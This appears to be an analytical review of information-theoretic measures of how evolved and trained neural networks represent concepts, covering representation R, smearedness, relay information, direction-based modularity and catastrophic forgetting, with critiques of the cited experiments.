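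Other kinds of network benefited less from the reward. Recurrent neural networks gained nothing, whatever the number of trials. In GP-Forests, which use a separate tree of mathematical operations to compute each memory and output node, the reward increased R, so the agents had more information about their world, but their performance hardly changed. Kirkpatrick's explanation is that the reward helps only systems that otherwise have difficulty forming representations, and GP-Forests already form them easily.

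Markov Brains with noisy gates showed the least consistent gain of the gate types tested. The counting problem described above may have contributed, because rewarding measured R could favour brains that merely switch between many states. Kirkpatrick did not test this explanation.

### Who chooses the features

R depends on a list of features that the experimenter chooses. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four features reflect their own bias about what matters and underestimate what an agent could discover. An agent that solved the task by tracking some other quantity, such as how many steps remain before the block lands, could have a low R despite an excellent memory. Kirkpatrick gives the reverse example, of a listed feature that doesn't matter. If the blocks came in two colours irrelevant to the task, an experimenter could list colour, but rewarding agents for knowing it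 would probably not help them.

Even with a good list, R shows only that the information is present. As Schossau, Adami and Hintze note, an agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond to it, while another may do well by reacting to its sensors with no representation at all. R also does not depend on how the memory encodes its contents. If someone replaced every memory state in a recording with a different one according to a fixed code, R would be the same, because the correlations would survive. A brain whose gates received the scrambled states would probably fail the task. The experimenter can decode the states because the recording includes the state of the world, but the agent has only its gates. Finding out whether the agent uses a piece of information requires an intervention, such as a knockout.

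*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) starts from the problem that the same string of bits can be an image or a sound file, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig argues that conscious experience cannot be ambiguous in this way if brain states alone determine it, and asks whether a network's wiring can determine what its nodes represent. Lässig measures ambiguity as a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the interpretation that remains once the representation is known. Unlike R, this measure does not require recording the network's activity.

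Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then shuffled their ten output neurons, one for each digit. To work out which neuron stood for which digit, Lässig measured how similar each output neuron's incoming connections were to those of the others. Lässig then tried all 3,628,800 orderings and chose the one whose pattern of similarities best matched an average from five networks with known labels. This method identified every output neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. Without dropout, it identified 38 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

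The method works because the similarities form a distinctive pattern. With only two output neurons there is one similarity, which is the same in both directions, so identification is no better than chance. But dropout is not always better. When Lässig trained a decoder to estimate how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, networks without dropout gave more accurate results.

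One objection is that the matching procedure is itself an outside key. Lässig replies that it finds structure already in the network, whereas an image format is a convention. The evidence supports him on structure, since the same pattern appears in separately trained networks and largely carries over between networks with different hidden layers. His reply is less convincing about meaning, because the procedure only identifies which neuron plays the same part as the one labelled "3" in the five reference networks, and a person supplied those labels. Lässig acknowledges that the measurement assumes a known context, including the dataset and the type of network, and suggests that a decoder trained on many varied networks could infer this context from the wiring. That decoder would still need a source for its labels.

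## Finding where a network keeps its information

A table of R for every pairing of a node with a feature of the world shows where an agent keeps its information. In their 2018 comparison of Markov Brains with two kinds of neural network, Hintze and colleagues built such tables with a row each for the block's size, location and direction, and a column for each of the ten memory nodes.

Smearedness measures how far one node carries several concepts, or one concept is spread over several nodes. Evolved brains are more smeared than a block-catching brain designed by an engineer, who would probably give each concept its own node.

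### Adding up the overlaps

Node 1 in this table is the example that Hintze and colleagues use, with a second node added for comparison:

| Bits of R | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.2 | 0 |
| Location | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Size | 0.3 | 0 |

The overlap between two concepts in a node is the smaller of their values. For node 1, direction and location overlap by 0.2, direction and size by 0.2, and location and size by 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Node 2 carries only one concept, so it adds nothing. The second kind of smearedness compares nodes instead of concepts. Only location appears in both nodes, so the overlap is 0.4.

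The labels for these two sums are swapped between the paper's text and its formulas. This matters little, because Kirkpatrick reports that the sums are highly correlated and uses only one of them.

A larger problem is that neither sum is adjusted for how much the network represents in total. Halving every value in the table would halve smearedness, though the layout would be the same. The table also omits information that exists only in combinations of nodes. If one node stores an unrelated coin flip and another stores the block's size XOR that coin flip, the two together determine the size, but each alone has an R of 0 for it. Smearedness is then 0 even though the concept is spread over two nodes.

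### Markov Brains, LSTMs and RNNs

In the recurrent neural network (RNN) that Hintze and colleagues used, each memory node takes a weighted sum of all the sensors and all ten memory values from the previous step. The hyperbolic tangent function (tanh) then converts the sum to a value between −1 and 1. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second set of stored values and operations that control what it adds to them and what it clears. In both networks almost everything connects to everything else, and evolution changes only the strengths of the connections, whereas in a Markov Brain the wiring itself evolves.

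The team compared the layouts of the evolved agents that reached a perfect score. To test robustness, they gave each sensor a fixed chance of showing a random value at every step and ran each brain 20 times at each noise level.

| | Markov Brains | LSTMs | RNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect agent (of 400) | 154 | 64 | 130 |
| Smearedness | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Robustness to sensor noise | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
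| Nodes that store the block's direction | A few, settled early in evolution | A few main ones with traces elsewhere, changing throughout | Nearly all |

### Does smearing make a network fragile?

Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make brains more vulnerable to noise. Their main evidence is a line fitted through three points, each showing the average smearedness and robustness of one substrate. This is weak evidence because three substrates can be ranked in only six ways, so their rankings on two unrelated measures would be exactly opposite one time in six.

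The RNNs' denser wiring could cause both the smearing and the fragility, without one causing the other. In an RNN, a wrong sensor reading affects every memory node at the next step, whereas in a Markov Brain it affects only the nodes written by gates that read that sensor. A better test would compare networks of the same type and total R that differ in how smeared they are. Hintze and colleagues plot the individual brains but report no correlation within each type.

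In *The role of ambient noise in the evolution of robust mental representations*, Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2019) evolved the same three substrates in noisy surroundings. The RNNs and LSTMs evolved more representation and performed much better, but their representations also became more smeared, and the networks became more vulnerable to internal noise. Markov Brains hardly changed. In the neural networks, smearing thus increased along with the ability to cope with outside noise, which does not fit well with the 2018 conclusion. Some of the increase in smearing may simply reflect the larger amount of R.

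Noise doesn't always lead to smearing. According to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, training with noise can produce specialised nodes that stay off most of the time in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs 0 until a node's input passes a threshold. Small amounts of noise don't affect a ReLU node well below its threshold, whereas a tanh node has no such off state.

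Kirkpatrick and Hintze also selected for smearedness directly, rewarding Markov Brains for more of it in some runs and less in others, on the block task and on a task that involved remembering and comparing two numbers. Neither reward improved performance. They then used a search method that keeps the best brain found for each combination of R and smearedness, and the best performers had intermediate amounts of both. This makes sense, since an agent that must combine size and direction to choose a move needs some part of its network to hold information about both. The experiment didn't test resistance to noise, so it doesn't settle whether smearing causes fragility.

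### Following information from input to output

A node can hold information that the network never uses. To deal with this, Hintze and Adami developed relay information, which counts only information that passes from a network's input to its output through a given set of nodes. They divide the hidden nodes, those between input and output, into a kept set and a removed set, and calculate what the input, the output and the kept nodes share once the states of the removed nodes are known:

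I_R = I(input : output : kept | removed)

Take a network that passes a single coin flip from input to output through two hidden nodes, A and B. Together the nodes always relay 1 bit, but separately their values depend on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | I_R of A, with B removed | I_R of B, with A removed |
|---|---|---|
| A copies the input, B is an unrelated coin flip | 1 | 0 |
| A and B both copy the input | 0 | 0 |
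| B is an unrelated coin flip, A stores input XOR B | 1 | 1 |

The table of R does not capture the case in the last row. The output there depends on both nodes, so each has a full bit of relay information.

Checking every set of nodes is slow because a layer of 20 nodes has more than a million possible sets. Hintze and Adami instead use a greedy search. It starts with a set of all the nodes, tests the effect of removing each one, and drops the one whose loss reduces relay information the least. It repeats this until one node is left, which takes 210 calculations for a layer of 20.

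They tested the method on a network with 20 hidden nodes, trained to recognise handwritten digits. As a control, they trained ten small networks, one for each digit, with two hidden nodes each, and joined them into a single network. They therefore knew in advance which two nodes should relay each digit, and the method found them.

| | Control | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the information | Mostly two nodes per digit | Spread irregularly over many nodes |
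| Variance in knockout effects explained by relay information | At least 75% | At least 45% |

They knocked out a node by fixing its value at 0. The regression behind these percentages also included the number of nodes knocked out, because knocking out more nodes usually does more damage. The weaker result for the ordinary network is more relevant, because practical networks don't consist of separate two-node parts.

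The greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, while checking every set took about 24 hours. The search's choice was close to the best but not always the best. Fewer than 0.9 percent of sets relayed more information, but there are 184,756 ways to choose ten nodes from 20, so that could still be more than 1,600 sets.

Redundant nodes are a harder problem. Suppose three nodes together relay a digit, and two others carry the same information. Hintze and Adami explain that once only these five are left, removing any one of them loses no information, so the search may end up with either group. This is true of a simpler measure, the information that the kept nodes hold by themselves, but their formula has the opposite effect. In the second row of the table above, removing either copy reduces relay information from 1 bit to 0, so both copies look indispensable when neither is. With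 either measure, the method can misjudge nodes that have duplicates. Knockouts can't easily correct this, because disabling one of two copies may do no damage. Hintze and Adami do not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks, but they also conclude that many nodes in their ordinary network hold redundant information.

The other difficulty is the amount of data. The researchers round each node to one of two values, so 20 nodes have 2^20, or about a million, possible states. With 60,000 images, at least 94 percent of those states cannot appear in the recording. Hintze and Adami reply that a trained network uses very few of them. They measured the hidden layer's entropy at 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common states, one for each digit. This answers the objection well for a task with ten possible outputs. They also estimate that the search could analyse 1,000 nodes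 in 24 hours, but a network that large, trained on a more varied task, might use far more states than any dataset could cover.

### When the information moves

The 2018 comparison used evolved neural networks, but practical ones learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) partly filled this gap in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* by training RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which, like LSTMs, have built-in controls for storing and clearing values. Each network had 12 memory nodes and had to remember three yes-or-no facts, such as a block's size, direction and brightness, and report them after a delay. The team trained 20 networks for each condition, all to at least 98 percent accuracy.

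Knocking out the nodes that relayed one fact damaged the network's answers about that fact more than its answers about the others. RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs all spread their information across nodes. In the GRUs and LSTMs, each fact settled in particular nodes within about three steps, while in the RNNs it often kept moving from node to node. This movement was clearest in RNNs trained with a fixed delay. RNNs trained with varying delays kept their information in place much more, presumably because an answer could be required at any time.

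The 2018 tables combine all the time steps in a recording. If a concept occupies one node at a time but moves between nodes, the combined table will show a little of it in each. Some of the smearing in the evolved RNNs might therefore be movement. Calculating a separate table for each time step would show whether it is.

Hintze, Najam and Schossau also describe a hypothetical node that holds two facts. It can take the values −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. Its sign shows brightness, and its distance from 0 shows size. Rounding the node's values to two, as in the 2023 study, would probably keep the brightness and lose the size.

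### Nodes or directions

R tables and relay information both use the node as the unit of analysis. This is questionable in a neural network, because each layer works with weighted sums of nodes. A particular weighted combination of many nodes, called a direction, may represent a concept even if no single node is devoted to it.

Suppose two independent concepts, x and y, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Node A holds (x + y)/2 and node B holds (x − y)/2. Each node carries half a bit of information about each concept, so both kinds of smearedness equal 1 bit. But A + B equals x and A − B equals y, so smearedness measured along these two directions is 0. Knocking out node A damages the information about both concepts, while removing the direction A + B removes x and leaves y intact.

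Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something similar in trained networks. They trained RNNs on 11 cognitive tasks and concentrated on two that require unrelated computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for a double dissociation, in which disabling one part of the network damages only the first task and disabling another part damages only the second. In this table of their scores, a higher number means a cleaner separation:

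| What they disabled | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual nodes | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The networks that used the tanh activation function had modules, but along directions that didn't match individual nodes, so they weren't visible node by node. Hintze's neural networks also use tanh, so their irregular layouts may hide a similar order, though nobody appears to have checked.

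These results call for some caution because Saha and colleagues specified which tasks their search should separate, and a more flexible search has more chances to succeed. They tested the results on separate data and ran controls to check that the search wasn't creating the structure. They also separated style from content in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, their grammar score was 0.33 when they could only sort the nodes into groups and 0.94 with the flexible map. The evidence for these image and language models comes from finding similar images or sentences, not from disabling parts of the models.

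Language models raise a further problem called superposition, in which many features share a limited number of dimensions. For example, a layer of two nodes can represent three concepts along three different directions, but no change of axes can give each concept its own axis. Researchers have responded with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity using a new set of features, ideally with one clear meaning each. Saha and colleagues point out that superposition is a different issue from modularity. Two computations can be spread over every node and still be separable, and superposition alone doesn't determine whether one can be disabled without harming the other.

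A table of R by node is therefore a poor starting point for interpreting current language models, because it could show heavy smearing even where the concepts are neatly separated. Researchers could instead calculate R or relay information for directions, since the formulas don't require nodes. Relay information would also help them check whether the network uses the information it holds. But a layer with 20 nodes has infinitely many directions, so researchers would first need another method to find candidates. Node-level analysis suits Markov Brains much better because their gates read individual on-off nodes.

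### Smearing and forgetting

In 2018, Hintze and colleagues suggested that smearing might also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task when it learns a new one. They proposed that new concepts would overlap with old ones and overwrite them, but did not test the idea. Hintze and Adami still treated it as an open question in 2023.

A recent experiment gives it partial support. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) report versions of the same study. The researchers trained networks on task A, then task B, then task A again. In each task, the networks learned where six plants belong on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. The angle in task B was the same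 as in task A, slightly different or very different. One type of network had 50 memory nodes that both tasks shared, and the other had two separate modules of 25 nodes, one for each task.

The team also varied the size of the starting weights. With large weights, the networks' activity varied along many independent directions, and the shared network did about as well as the modular one. With small weights, the activity varied along only a few, and the shared network forgot much more of task A when the two tasks differed. When the tasks had the same rule, sharing did little harm.

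The modular network's success is less informative than it looks because the design practically rules out forgetting. While the network learns task B, the module for task A receives only zeros. According to the published equations, that module's activity then stays at 0, so training cannot change its weights. The design also works only because the experimenters route each task to the right module.

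The shared network is the better test of the 2018 conjecture. It used the same nodes for both tasks throughout, yet it forgot badly only when it had few directions available and the tasks conflicted, so sharing nodes is not enough to cause forgetting. The results better fit a revised conjecture that forgetting occurs when conflicting tasks compete for the same few directions. This is still uncertain because, as Korte and colleagues acknowledge, changing the starting weights also changes how a network learns. They also did not measure smearedness, and the two short tasks they used differ greatly from the varied training of a large model.

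A network that keeps its tasks completely separate cannot use what it learned in one to help with another. Korte and colleagues recommend that related tasks share directions and conflicting tasks use different ones. Kirkpatrick's best Markov Brains had intermediate smearedness, which also suggests that networks should not minimize overlap.
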